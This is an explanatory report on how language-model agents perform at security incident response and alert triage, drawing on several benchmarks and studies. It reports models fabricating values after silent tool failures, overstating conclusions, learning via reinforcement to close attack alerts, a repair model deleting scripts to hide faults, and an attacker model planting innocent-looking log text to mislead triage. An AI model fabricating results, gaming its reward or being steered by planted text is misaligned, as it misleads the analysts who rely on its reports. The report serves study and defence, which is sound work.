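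Models scored lower on planning than on detection mostly because their repair plans were incomplete, and much less because the plans were wrong. Wang and colleagues found that the models usually proposed a sensible first step, such as stopping a malicious program, but left out later ones, such as replacing the leaked passwords or confirming that the company's service still worked. On the server running Log4j, a logging library with a well-known flaw, GPT-5.5 scored 96.5% for detection, the highest detection score on any server, but 33.3% for planning.

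On another server, which ran Windows, the attacker guessed the weak password of a helpdesk account and then exploited a badly protected system service to gain full control. Nearly every model found the malicious programs that the attacker installed afterwards, but almost none worked out how the attacker got in, which required going through the login events on the disk. Only Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed changing the password and fixing the service, while the other models' plans would have removed the malicious programs but left the server vulnerable to the same attack.

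Across the ten servers, the models averaged 75.4% for detecting malicious programs, files and connections, but 58.8% for detecting persistence, which can sit in a settings file for months without attracting the attention a running program does. No model was best at everything. Only the GPT models found two backdoors on the Log4j server that run when someone logs in, yet these models were among the weakest planners.

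The agents still did much better than older automation. Alibaba's production scanner, which compares files with known malware and settings with fixed rules, scored 2.1% on persistence on the same disks, while the weakest model, MiniMax M2.5, scored 38.4%. The scanner also doesn't write a repair plan. An agent that finds six out of ten backdoors is a large improvement for a team that would otherwise rely on the scanner, but its report doesn't prove that the server is clean.

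Part of the shortfall may come from the instructions, which asked for a comprehensive report but did not explain how to search. Wang and colleagues raised many of the scores by supplying a written search routine. Newer models should also do better. Claude Opus, GLM, DeepSeek and Qwen all improved between versions in this test, and several developers have since released stronger models. But Kimi K2.6 planned worse than K2.5, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored below the smaller Gemini 3 Flash.

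### Finding the evidence and knowing what to ask

Tests differ in how much searching they leave to the agent, which makes their scores hard to compare. At one extreme, a test gives the model the evidence directly, with no searching required. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick computer activity logs from 51 scenarios. The models read the logs in blocks and either judged whether an attack had taken place or identified a particular kind of attacker activity.

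On scenarios from a public dataset by DARPA, the American defence research agency, all five models flagged all five attacks. For the Gemini models this was not much of an achievement, since Gemini 2.5 Pro also flagged 116 of 145 harmless blocks and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 115. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini flagged 12 each. A separate task was to find *lateral movement*, meaning an attacker's moves from one computer to another, and here the models missed most of what was in front of them:

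| Model | Attacks flagged | Harmless blocks flagged | Lateral movements found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5 of 5 | 12 of 145 | 1 of 19 |
| GPT-5 mini | 5 of 5 | 12 of 145 | 3 of 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 5 | 116 of 145 | 6 of 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 of 5 | 115 of 145 | 7 of 19 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5 of 5 | 24 of 145 | 1 of 19 |

The columns for attacks and lateral movements come from different scenarios, so they do not show a model judging a case correctly and then failing to explain it. The lateral-movement task was also strict, because a model had to name the time and the target computer. Each model read one block at a time, so it could not connect events in different blocks. Even so, an agent that runs a perfect search may overlook what the search returns.

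The difficulty depended on what the models were looking for. GPT-5 found both cases of data theft in the DARPA scenarios and, when it read condensed logs, all five in the scenarios that Anand and colleagues recorded themselves. When models identified an attack correctly, their explanations were mostly accurate and seldom included invented details.

SIABench, a benchmark by Jajodia and colleagues, leaves more of the work to the agent. In one of its two parts, triage, the agent receives an alert and a short recording of the network traffic around it, and decides whether the alert is real. It has to run tools to read the recording, but it does not have to work out where to look. On the main set of 100 alerts, GPT-5 judged 98 correctly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 96, DeepSeek-Reasoner 89 and GPT-4o mini 75.

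The other part has 25 investigations, with a total of 229 questions about network recordings, copies of computer memory, malicious files and logs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered every question correctly in 8 of the 25, and GPT-5 did so in 5. Among the older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 4, GPT-4o in 3, and DeepSeek-Reasoner, Gemini 1.5 Pro, o3-mini and GPT-4o mini in 1 each. The three Llama 3.1 models (8B, 70B and 405B) did so in none.

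Much of the drop from 98 out of 100 to 5 out of 25 comes from the scoring, which counts an investigation as complete only if every question is answered correctly. GPT-5 correctly answered about 81% of the questions in an average investigation. With nine questions per investigation, an agent with that success rate would complete only about 4 of the 25 if mistakes fell at random. It is fairer to compare 98% with 81%, although the two figures come from different sets of cases. GPT-5 still got roughly one question in five wrong or left it unanswered.

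One mistake in an investigation can lead to others. An agent that fails to extract a malicious PDF from a traffic recording cannot answer any later question about the PDF. Jajodia and colleagues found that such dependencies, along with incorrect commands, were the main reasons for failure in GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5. Older models also had trouble with *shallow investigation*, which means settling for an obvious clue. When asked which computer was scanning the network for openings, the weaker models chose the address with the most traffic, while the stronger ones looked for an address trying many different ports (the numbered entry points on a computer).

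Shallow investigation is not among the main reasons for failure in the two newest models, but SecRespond, which tested even newer models, gives reason to doubt that the problem is disappearing. The SIABench questions point the agent to specific evidence. One begins, "Is there any evidence of port scanning in the network traffic?" In SecRespond, the agent is not asked whether the attacker changed *.bashrc*, and 15 of the 23 models did not report the change. Following a lead properly and realising that there may be other leads seem to be separate skills, and the newer models have improved more clearly at following leads.

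Another experiment by Jajodia and colleagues is consistent with this. Their agent normally worked on one question at a time. When it had to handle an investigation's questions together, its score with GPT-5 fell from 88% to 75% on network recordings and from 76% to 62% on computer memory. The evidence and questions were the same, but the agent had to divide its effort among the questions.

The SIABench investigations come from training websites, so publicly available solutions could have inflated the scores. Jajodia and colleagues reworded the questions and removed recognisable names to reduce this risk. They also tested GPT-5 on four challenges published after its training data ended, and it answered 17 of 20 questions correctly. Memorised answers therefore probably explain little of GPT-5's result, although most of the new challenges were easy.

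Another benchmark, ExCyTIn-Bench, also supplies detailed questions about an incident and has the agent find the answers. As Anand and colleagues describe it, the agent can query a database of logs from Microsoft services. This is closer to everyday SOC work than reading logs that someone else has selected, because a badly written query can miss the relevant records. But the agent still doesn't have to decide what to ask. On Dana's alert, the useful question was whether the same network address had appeared on any other account. An agent given that question needs one search to find the two other payroll clerks, but an agent without it has to suspect there are other victims before seeing any sign of them.

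## Shortcuts in gathering and weighing evidence

An agent has to decide when it has searched enough and what the results mean, and it can get either decision wrong. On Dana's alert, it could search the wrong hour for the intruder's address, find nothing and close the case. It could also accept the phone approval as proof that Dana had signed in. In tests, agents have made both kinds of mistake often enough to call them habits.

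### Five ways to organise the same model

The most detailed record of these habits comes from ALERT-BENCH, the benchmark behind Tsegai and colleagues' test of five agent designs. They took a public recording of a network's logs, covering four days and an attack in several stages, and replayed it into a working SIEM. Each agent started from a single alert and could run four kinds of search over the surrounding logs before closing or escalating it. All five designs used GPT-4.1 with the same tools and the same 1,247 alerts, so the differences come from how each design organised the work:

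| Design | How it reaches a verdict | Tool calls allowed | Attack alerts closed (of 225) | Harmless alerts escalated (of 1,022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Searches briefly, then decides in one pass | 3 | 91 (40.4%) | 1 |
| ReAct | Chooses each search after reading the last result | 5 | 116 (51.6%) | 15 |
| Self-Consistency | Runs ReAct three times and takes the majority verdict | 15 | 122 (54.2%) | 3 |
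| Self-Refine | Criticises its own verdict and may change it | 7 | 115 (51.1%) | 65 |
| Chain-of-Verification | Writes checking questions, answers them and may change its verdict | 10 | 158 (70.2%) | 69 |

(Several of these counts are worked out from the published scores.)

Every design closed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. The simplest design did best and used about 5,100 tokens per alert, while Chain-of-Verification did worst and used about 33,400.

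The designs could have caught most of the missed attacks with the tools provided. Only 26 of the 225 attack alerts got past all five designs, and at least one design escalated each of the other 199. A SOC that ran all five and escalated an alert whenever any of them did would miss 11.6% of the attacks. It would also have to run five investigations per alert and send analysts 27% of all alerts, including 143 harmless ones.

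A weakness in the benchmark affects how far its scores can be trusted. Two detection rules for failed web requests produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts, and in this sample neither rule fired on anything harmless. A one-line program that escalated every alert from those two rules would have caught 97.8% of the attacks with no false alarms. That beats all five designs and AIDA, the system Tsegai and colleagues built later, which missed 3.1%. On a network where broken links cause the same errors, the program would flood analysts with false alarms. The five designs were not trained on these alerts, so they could not have learned this rule from them, but an agent that was trained on them could learn it and score very well.

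### Closing after empty results

ReAct closed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, and 30.3% when at least one did. The figures were 96.2% and 37.6% for Self-Refine, and 80.0% and 27.6% for Direct-Prompt. On harmless alerts, the closing rate differed by at most 2.8 percentage points depending on whether a search returned a record, because the agents closed nearly all of those alerts anyway. In effect, the agents closed alerts by default and seldom escalated an attack unless a search had returned a record.

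Each additional empty result also seemed to make the agents less likely to escalate. When none of its searches came back empty, ReAct escalated 86.5% of attack alerts, but after two empty results it escalated only 11.9%. Self-Refine's rate fell from 84.2% to 49.1% after two and 18.6% after three or more. This helps to explain why ReAct did worse than Direct-Prompt despite having more searches. On the 120 attack alerts where both found records, they escalated similar numbers (79 for ReAct and 85 for Direct-Prompt), but ReAct found no records at all much more often.

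Closing an alert after finding nothing was no safer than closing one picked at random. Of the 1,148 such closures, 211 (18.4%) were attacks, compared with 18.0% of all the alerts in the test. When the agent had found at least one record, about 9% of its closures were attacks (391 of roughly 4,400, again worked out from the published scores), which is about half the rate but still a lot of missed attacks.

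Attacks are so rare that a SOC would have trouble noticing this problem from its own results. To detect it, the SOC would have to group closed cases by whether the agent found anything, and check a sample of each group for attacks.

### When an empty result is informative

An empty result is evidence that an alert is harmless only if the same search would usually have returned something in an attack. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

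*odds of an attack after the search = odds before × (chance of an empty result in an attack ÷ chance of an empty result in a harmless case)*

In ALERT-BENCH, 18.8% of the investigations of attack alerts and 18.3% of the investigations of harmless alerts ended in a closure with no records. The ratio of the two rates is 1.02, so such a closure barely changes the odds that an alert was an attack.

Suppose the agent on Dana's alert starts with a 20% chance of an attack, or odds of 1 to 4. It searches for the unfamiliar network address on other accounts and finds nothing. What this is worth depends on the search (the numbers are invented, apart from the 44% explained below):

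| Search | Returns something in an attack | Returns something in a harmless case | Chance of an attack after an empty result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right hour, all accounts | 90% | 5% | 2.6% |
| Finds traces less than half the time | 44% | 5% | 13% |
| Wrong hour | 0% | 0% | 20% |

The agent sees the same empty result in all three rows.

The 44% comes from a test of how often agents find evidence that is in the logs. In *APTInvestBench*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 56 attacks from published reports and hid their traces among 16.4 million log records. They then removed some of the logs, for instance by keeping only the records from individual computers or only those from the network. For each of the attacker's actions, they worked out which combinations of records would prove it, so they could tell whether the evidence was missing from the logs or the agent had failed to find it.

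On average, eleven models found enough evidence for 44.3% of the actions that the available logs could prove, but cited enough of it in their reports for only 25.0%. The main comparison used ten of the 56 attacks. The 44% in the table is only a rough stand-in for how often a search would reveal an attack, because it measures single actions rather than whole attacks. The task was hard partly because 70% of the provable actions needed at least two records. For example, an agent might find a record showing that process number 4,312 created a file, but need another record to learn which program that was.

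Removing some logs also changed what the agents found in the rest. When agents had only the records from individual computers, the share of provable actions they backed with citations fell by 1.6 percentage points. But they no longer gave adequate support for 35.5% of the actions they had supported with the full logs, although the remaining records could still prove all of them. Gains on other actions offset most of this loss. A SOC that stops collecting one kind of log therefore can't assume that its agent will still find everything the remaining logs can prove.

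Before an empty result counts towards closing an alert, a person or a program has to check the search. The most basic check is whether the query could have matched anything. When a query returns no rows, *CTI-REALM* (2026), a benchmark for agents that write detection rules, recommends comparing the column names with the database's own list, loosening exact text matches and removing the time limits. It also recommends sampling the table to see what real values look like. Another useful check is to run the query for an event known to be in the data. If a search for Dana's logins at 03:12 doesn't return the login that raised the alert, an empty result from the same search on other accounts isn't evidence that they had no logins.

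The logs must also cover the right systems and dates, and the attack must be of a kind that leaves such records. When someone probes a web server, the strange request quoted in the alert may be the only trace, and a search for follow-up activity will then find nothing whether or not the request was hostile. Most of the attack alerts in ALERT-BENCH were of this kind, and for these the agent should have put more weight on the alert itself.

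A search can also fail while appearing to succeed. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) gives the example of a tool that returns only the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, which the agent then reports as "the records". If the evidence of an intruder is in record 1,001, the agent misses it and has no sign that the results are incomplete.

Whether a tool reports an error strongly affects whether the model answers truthfully. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash by asking it for facts such as an account balance and making the lookup return nothing usable. When the tool reported an error, the model always said that the lookup had failed. When the tool reported success but returned a blanked-out value, 45.3% of the answers either stated a value the tool had not supplied or invented a reason for refusing. For empty results,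 the figure was 8.1%.

Gemini 2.5 Flash is an older model, and none of the tasks involved a security investigation. When Sethi and colleagues added one sentence requiring the model to state, before answering, whether the retrieval had worked, false answers fell from 14.1% to 0.9% overall. A SIEM tool can help by returning different messages for "no matching records", "search failed" and "you do not have permission to see these records". The agent still has to work out whether "no matching records" is informative.

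### Reviewing its own answer, and stopping too soon

Asking the agent to check its work sounds like the obvious cure, but in ALERT-BENCH it made things worse. Self-Refine and Chain-of-Verification each reached a verdict, reviewed it with the whole investigation still in front of the model, and sometimes changed it:

| Design | Verdicts changed | Wrong verdicts repaired | Right verdicts spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
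| Self-Refine | 95 | 16 | 79 |
| Chain-of-Verification | 157 | 25 | 132 |

The two reviews made the results worse in different ways. Self-Refine mostly changed closures to escalations, and its false alarms rose from 8 to 65. Chain-of-Verification reduced the number of attacks caught from 121 to 67 and also added false alarms. Neither review caught more attacks, as an overcautious reviewer would have.

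Self-Refine made 74 of its 95 changes without retrieving any new records. It reinterpreted the evidence it already had, which gives little reason to expect a better answer. Review can still catch errors, as when Slack's critic, which runs as a separate model call, caught an exposed credential that an expert agent had judged secure. Self-Consistency took a majority vote of three separate investigations and didn't spoil answers the way Self-Refine did. But all three investigations leaned towards closing the case, and the vote couldn't correct mistakes that most of them made.

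None of the five designs consistently searched harder before closing an alert than before escalating one. Across the designs, the average number of tool calls before closing was between 0.86 and 1.25 times the number before escalating. Agents should search harder before closing, because a closed alert may get no further attention, while an analyst will look again at an escalated one.

Four of the five designs also made fewer searches that returned records before closing an alert than before escalating one. ReAct averaged 0.92 before closing and 1.24 before escalating, and Chain-of-Verification averaged 1.68 and 2.55. These figures partly repeat the finding about empty results, since an agent that closes alerts when it finds nothing will have found less before closing. The number of tool calls is a better measure of effort, and it did not differ consistently between closed and escalated alerts.

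### The same problem in newer models

Newer models may not share GPT-4.1's habits. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested Gemini 4 in November 2026 on a simulated company. The company, modelled on Google's public descriptions of its own systems, has 200 staff, 343 devices, 166 servers and about 415,000 log events a day. The simulation includes 26 types of attack, along with harmless activity that resembles them, such as engineers using emergency access during a real outage.

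Conventional software first combines weak signals into alerts. In a two-day run, of which Canale scored the last day and a half, this software detected 39 of 73 attacks. The model then read each alert with up to 25 of the events behind it and some background, such as the person's job and usual hours. If it judged the activity harmless with a stated confidence of at least 0.7, the alert closed. Canale also tried a version in which the model could run its own searches:

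| Triage | False alarms reaching analysts per day | Attack alerts closed | Detected attacks left with no alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 32.7 | none | none |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.7 | 31 of 59 | 17 of 39 |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 21 of 59 | 12 of 39 |
| Gemini 4 with search tools | 9.3 | 18 of 46 | 9 of 39 |

The last column matters most because an attack can raise several alerts, so the team may still find it after the model closes one. Gemini 4 removed about 90% of the false alarms, but it also closed every alert for 12 of the 39 detected attacks, so those attacks no longer appeared in the analysts' queue.

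This is more a failure to weigh evidence than to gather it, because the model saw at least one event from the attack in each alert counted in the "attack alerts closed" column. Canale found no answer that cited an event missing from the case, and when the case was a real attack, 68% of the events that Gemini 4 cited belonged to it. The model often saw the right events but interpreted them as innocent. With background information, Flash-Lite kept 30% of all the attacks in view, compared with 21% without it, and the number of false alarms was the same.

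When Gemini 4 ran its own searches, it caught three more attacks but raised almost three times as many false alarms. There were so few attacks that the difference of three could easily be due to chance.

The study has one author, its data are simulated, and these results come from a single run. Even ignoring the artificial setting, 12 out of 39 is compatible with a true loss rate of about 19% to 46%. Gemini 4 ran at a low reasoning setting and might do better at a higher one. The simulated company also suffers about 49 attacks a day, far more than a real company of its size. At a real company, the model might lose only an attack or two a year, but that could be a third of the attacks the software had detected. As a remedy, Canale proposes a closing policy, a set of fixed rules outside the model that determine which alerts it may close.

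*Not Until the Evidence Says So* (Bi, Wang and Ma, 2026) found a related weakness outside security. It tested models on evidence from real investigations of transport accidents, chemical accidents and vehicle defects. The model requested evidence over several turns, then either stated a cause or left the case open and named what was missing. In 41 of the 64 test cases, the official investigators had been unable to determine the cause.

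Gemini 3.8 Flash identified the right cause in 84% of cases, but 91% of its answers presented something as established when the evidence only suggested it. It settled on a cause in 17 of the 41 undetermined cases. One involved a small aircraft that failed to climb and hit trees. The model wrote that the precise mechanical reason could not be determined, but marked the case as closed.

Bi and colleagues also tested whether the model reached a conclusion less often when the evidence for it was missing. They took cases with a known cause and removed the items that supported the conclusion or, as a control, the same number of other items. A careful investigator should reach a conclusion much less often without the supporting items. Gemini 3.8 Flash reached one only 7 percentage points less often than in the control. Some of the removed facts may have survived elsewhere in the file, which would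 shrink the difference, but in the same test the difference was 26 points for a small model trained for the task.

A SOC could run this test on its own agent by taking alerts that the agent correctly closed, hiding the records that explained them, and checking whether the agent still closes them. If it does, its verdict didn't depend on the explanation in its report.

The accident study has a problem similar to the two-rule problem in ALERT-BENCH. Some agencies usually determine a cause and others usually don't, so a program that looked only at where a case came from scored 83.0 on the main measure, while Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 79.3. Bi and colleagues therefore also scored cases from the same source separately. On that measure the program can do no better than chance (50), and the model scored 77.0. The equivalent in a SOC test is to compare attack alerts with harmless ones raised by the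 same detection rule.

### Innocent explanations written by the attacker

An intruder can choose some of the text in the logs that an agent reads during its investigation, and can use that text to make hostile activity look routine. Canale measured how often this works against a model that triages alone, using a second model as the attacker. The attacking model saw only the verdict and could try again.

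Flash-Lite closed 19 of 46 attack cases before the attacker added anything. Of the other 27, it closed 22% after one attempt to mislead it and 56% within eight. Gemini 4 closed 4 of 28 cases before the attacker added anything. Of the other 24, it closed 17% after one attempt and no more in up to four attempts. The newer model was clearly harder to mislead, although that 17% is only four cases. About four in five attempts backfired by leading Gemini 4 to call the activity malicious, so an attacker who keeps trying is likely to attract attention.

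The model's instructions already told it to treat every field as untrusted data and never as a command. That guards against text that gives the model orders, but not against false explanations, which look like the ordinary notes and labels that explain thousands of harmless events. The model can't tell from the text alone whether an explanation is true.

The agent therefore needs to check who could have written each piece of evidence. An innocent explanation should count only if a source outside the suspect's control confirms it. On Dana's alert, a booking held by the company's travel office would be good evidence of a holiday, but anything entered through Dana's own account would not, because someone else may be using that account.

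### Reassurance from honest tools

An agent can make a similar mistake when nobody is trying to mislead it. A reputation service may report that an address has no history of abuse, or a scanner may report that a file is clean. Such reports can be accurate without showing that the activity was harmless. On Dana's alert, the login system correctly reported that the second check succeeded, but the check used a phone that the attacker had added eleven minutes earlier.

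Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, studied how models handle such statements when they are false. Their models looked for security flaws in program code, with notes from an analysis tool beside it. Some notes falsely said that a necessary safety check was present (a false assurance), and others that an existing check was missing (a false alarm). The model had the code and could look for itself. Across eleven model configurations and 16,572 audits, the two kinds of error had very different effects:

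- False assurances lowered the share of real flaws that models detected by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same lines.
- False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, and in some configurations they raised it, because the model went to the line in question and found the check.

One model, deepseek-chat, disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. According to Liu and Gao, this is because a warning that something is missing prompts the model to search for it, while a statement that it is present ends the search. But Qwen-plus disputed false assurances slightly more often than false alarms, and Kimi K2.6, which called almost everything flawed, was hardly affected by either.

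To test whether proving that a check is absent is harder than finding one that exists, Liu and Gao gave deepseek-chat the claims in a separate step and asked only whether each was true. This time it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. So it could recognise most of the false assurances, but usually hadn't checked them during the audit.

Telling the model to be more careful did not work reliably. Rewording the assurances as claims to verify raised accuracy by 18 points on the first set of code, but by only 7 points on new code, which could have been chance. Moving the checking into a separate step worked better. A first model call compared each note with the code, and the audit then received a list of the notes that the code contradicted. On 300 new pairs of flawed and repaired code, this raised deepseek-chat's detection of flaws from 54% to 66% when the assurances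 were false, with no loss when the notes were true. For Qwen-plus, the gain was half as large and not statistically significant.

This also helps explain why the self-reviews in ALERT-BENCH went so badly. Self-Refine reviewed its whole verdict, usually with no new evidence. Liu and Gao's extra step checked one claim at a time against the code, which could prove the claim wrong.

Checking is harder in incident response because the evidence for a claim is rarely stored with it. To check "the second factor was approved", an agent has to look up which phone approved it and when that phone was added to the account. Such checks are most useful for statements that would close an alert, because models in the code study tended to accept those. They also take time, and a SOC that bought an agent for its speed will be tempted to skip them.

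## What a triage model learns from its training and rewards

Most of the habits described so far appeared in general-purpose models that nobody had trained for triage. A SOC can also train a small model on its own past alerts. Such a model can run on the SOC's own hardware, answer in under a second and recognize local attacks, but it can also learn shortcuts from the training alerts.

There are two usual ways to train a triage model. In supervised tuning, the model sees solved cases, each an alert paired with the correct answer, and training makes the model more likely to give that answer. One pass through all the cases is called an epoch. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely.

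Canale applied both to Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model with four billion parameters, using 1,208 alerts from the simulated company. The simulation records which events belong to attacks, so a program could grade every answer.

### What solved cases teach

Supervised tuning teaches a model to copy incidental features of the solved cases along with the intended lessons. The answers Canale trained on all stated a confidence of 0.9, and the tuned models stated 0.9 on every alert, whether or not their answer was correct. Reinforcement learning did not change this, because the reward did not depend on the stated confidence. A SOC that required a confidence of at least 0.9 before such a model could close an alert would have let it close every alert it called harmless. The models' written summaries also repeated a stock sentence from the training answers, so an analyst could not use the summaries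 to check the models' reasoning.

Canale recommends leaving confidence out of the training answers, calculating it from the probability the model assigns to its own verdict, and checking it against alerts kept out of training. The study did not test this.

A shortcut in the verdict itself can be harder to spot than a constant 0.9, because the model may still get excellent test scores, as happened in another part of the same study. MalConv is a neural network that reads the raw bytes of a program file and estimates whether the file is malicious. Canale trained it on 184,103 Windows files, and on new files of the same kinds it detected 99.92% of the malware while flagging only 0.1% of the harmless files.

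The harmless files came from software built with a few known toolchains. A toolchain is the compiler and related programs that turn source code into a finished program, and it leaves recognisable traces in the result. Canale had kept back 3,634 harmless files built with a different toolchain, Microsoft's. MalConv gave 18% of them a score above 0.999, meaning almost certainly malicious. With a threshold strict enough to flag at most 1% of these files, MalConv detected no malware.

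In the planned system, suspicious files go to a sandbox, an isolated machine where the team can run them safely. At the ordinary threshold, MalConv would send the sandbox 0.09% of harmless files built with familiar toolchains, but 29.9% of those built with the unfamiliar one. It had partly learned to recognise familiar toolchains instead of malware. A version that read whole files, rather than only the first two megabytes, did no better.

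A simpler classifier that used facts about a file's structure still detected 99.2% of the malware when Canale tested it against the unfamiliar toolchain. Structural facts can also mislead a classifier. On macOS, 65% of the malware files in the training period were universal binaries, which run on two kinds of processor, while none of the harmless files were. A classifier that read only file headers separated the two groups almost perfectly. In the newest two weeks of data, only 17% of the malware was universal, and the same classifier did little better than guessing.

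Researchers call an accidental link between a feature and the right answer a spurious correlation. Spurious correlations have long been a problem in security machine learning. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a review of security research on language models, reported that they were likely present in more than 20% of the papers it covered.

### When closing an alert pays

In reinforcement learning, a model can also earn its reward in ways the designer did not intend. *Lightweight Yet Secure* (2026) describes a model that learned to repair insecure scripts. At some stages of training it deleted most or all of the script, which hid the faults. The problem with Canale's reward is less obvious. For each verdict, the model earned:

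| Verdict | If the alert is an attack | If the alert is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Close | −1 | +1 |
| Send to review | +0.5 | 0 |
| Call malicious | +1 | −0.5 |

(Smaller terms paid the model for citing the attack's own events and charged it for citing events that did not exist. The calculation below leaves them out.)

This looks sensible, since closing an attack is the worst result in the table. But suppose a group of alerts all look alike to the model, and a share *p* of them are attacks. Closing them earns, on average:

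*(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−1) = 1 − 2p*

Sending them to review earns 0.5*p*, so closing them earns a higher reward whenever 1 − 2*p* is greater than 0.5*p*, that is, when *p* is below 0.4.

If 30 of 100 such alerts are attacks, closing all 100 earns 70 points for the harmless ones and loses 30 for the attacks, a total of 40. Sending all 100 to review earns 15. The reward is therefore higher for closing every alert, although no SOC would accept missing 30 attacks.

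Calling an alert malicious has an expected reward of 1.5*p* − 0.5, where *p* is the probability of an attack, and becomes the best choice once *p* passes 0.5. An unsure analyst would naturally choose review, but review has the highest expected reward only when *p* is between 0.4 and 0.5.

The obvious remedy is a larger penalty for closing an alert that is a real attack. With a penalty of 5 instead of 1, closing earns 1 − 6*p*, so it is the better choice only when *p* is below about 0.15. For a penalty of *L*, the threshold is 1 ÷ (*L* + 1.5). A SOC that wanted a person to see every alert with more than a 1% chance of being an attack would need a penalty of about 98.5.

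The grader has the correct label for each training alert, so the model always loses points for closing an alert about a real attack. The incentive to close comes from attacks and harmless alerts that the model cannot tell apart. These may well include a new kind of attack that resembles routine work.

### What happened to unfamiliar attacks

When the training data covered all the attack types, reinforcement learning appeared to work. On alerts from three new simulated periods, the supervised model wrongly closed 26.9% of the attack alerts. After reinforcement learning, it wrongly closed 15.6% and still cleared 97% of the false alarms. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a much larger commercial model, wrongly closed 45.2% of the same attack alerts.

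Canale then trained the model again without ten of the 26 attack types, and tested it on those. (Only four of the ten produced alerts that reached the model, 83 alerts in all.) The result reversed:

| Training | Familiar attack alerts closed (of 170) | Held-out attack alerts closed (of 83) | False alarms closed (of 159) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supervised epoch | 10.6% | 36.1% | 89.3% |
| Two supervised epochs | 2.4% | 13.3% | 88.7% |
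| Reinforcement, run 1 | 33.5% | 85.5% | 98.7% |
| Reinforcement, run 2 | 14.1% | 56.6% | 95.0% |
| Reinforcement, run 3 | 17.1% | 67.5% | 94.3% |
| Reinforcement, held close to the starting model | 17.1% | 71.1% | 95.0% |
| Run 2 repeated with a penalty of 5 | 13.5% | 43.4% | 96.2% |
| Run 3 repeated with a penalty of 5 | 17.6% | 69.9% | 96.2% |

All six reinforcement runs started from the one-epoch supervised model, and each closed more alerts of every kind than that model did. Training the supervised model for a second epoch instead made it close fewer attack alerts and about as many false alarms as before.

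Of the 83 held-out alerts, 56 concern a single type of attack, in which someone uses emergency access to the company's systems when there is no emergency. The one-epoch supervised model closed 25 of these and the two-epoch model 10, while the reinforcement runs with the original penalty closed between 41 and 55. This attack was removed from training, so the remaining examples of emergency access were presumably engineers dealing with real outages. The model's instructions also list emergency access during incidents as a common harmless activity. A rule that emergency access is harmless would fit everything the model had seen, but Canale did not test whether it had learned that rule. The effect also extends to other alerts. The worst run closed 71 of the 83 alerts, so it closed at least 15 of the 27 that did not involve emergency access. The supervised model closed 5 of those 27.

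Canale hypothesises that reinforcement learning taught the model that the reward favours closing alerts, and that the effect was greatest for unfamiliar attacks because the model considered them least likely to be attacks. Testing this directly would require the probability of an attack that the model assigned to each alert, which can't be inferred from its stated figure because it always states 0.9. The first experiment also complicates the explanation, since reinforcement learning there reduced the share of attack alerts that the model closed. Canale suggests that the reward may move the model towards the same balance whether it starts by closing more alerts or fewer.

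Research outside security offers some support for the idea. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) tested whether average payoffs predict which answer a model learns to give. In one task, a model judged whether a short Python program was correct. Answering "correct" always earned a fixed amount, even when the program had a bug. Answering "buggy" could earn more, but only if the model supplied an input that made the program fail.

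Across seven set-ups, including logic puzzles and school mathematics, no run ended with the model abandoning the honest answer when that answer earned more reward on average at the start. When it earned clearly less, the model usually abandoned it. When it earned only slightly less, some runs on the logic puzzles returned to the honest answer because the model got better at supplying valid evidence for it.

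Bottman and Oblomkov also found that rewarding models for saying "correct" about correct programs made them more likely, at first, to say it about buggy ones. If the same happened in triage, rewarding a model for closing false alarms would also make it close more attacks, even though it loses points for each attack it closes. Canale's results fit this, because closures of attacks and of false alarms rose together.

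These results do not fit the common view that reinforcement learning copes better with unfamiliar data than supervised tuning does. *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026) summarises several studies that support that view, including one that found supervised tuning tends to make models memorise their examples. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) describes a model that screens users' requests for harmful content. Heavy supervised tuning made it flag too many harmless requests, and its developers added reinforcement learning to correct this.

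But the screening model could go wrong in much the same way as Canale's. When the harmless examples used for reinforcement resembled those from supervised tuning, it earned nearly full reward in training but got worse at recognising harmless requests in the test. Canale's model was also earning almost all the available reward before reinforcement began, which left it few cases to learn from. The reward and the examples may matter more than the choice of training method.

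### How a larger penalty can cancel out

Repeating run 2 with the penalty for closing an attack raised from 1 to 5 lowered wrongful closures from 56.6% to 43.4%, but in run 3 they went from 67.5% to 69.9% after the same change. If the incentive was the cause of wrongful closures, the larger penalty should have cut them sharply.

Part of the reason is the training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each alert, the model writes a group of answers, eight in this study, and GRPO compares them with each other:

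*score = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group*

The standard deviation measures how far apart the rewards are. Suppose the alert is an attack, seven answers send it to review and one closes it:

| Penalty for closing | Group average | Closure minus average | Standard deviation | Closure's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | −1.31 | 0.53 | −2.47 |
| 5 | −0.19 | −4.81 | 1.94 | −2.47 |

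The larger penalty pushes the closure's reward further below the group's average, but it increases the standard deviation in the same proportion, so dividing by the standard deviation cancels the extra effect. This happens in any group with only two levels of reward.

A third reward level has limited benefit. If one answer closes the attack, one calls it malicious and six send it to review, the larger penalty lowers the closure's score only from −2.36 to −2.47. It also cuts the score of the best answer, "malicious", from 1.07 to 0.57.

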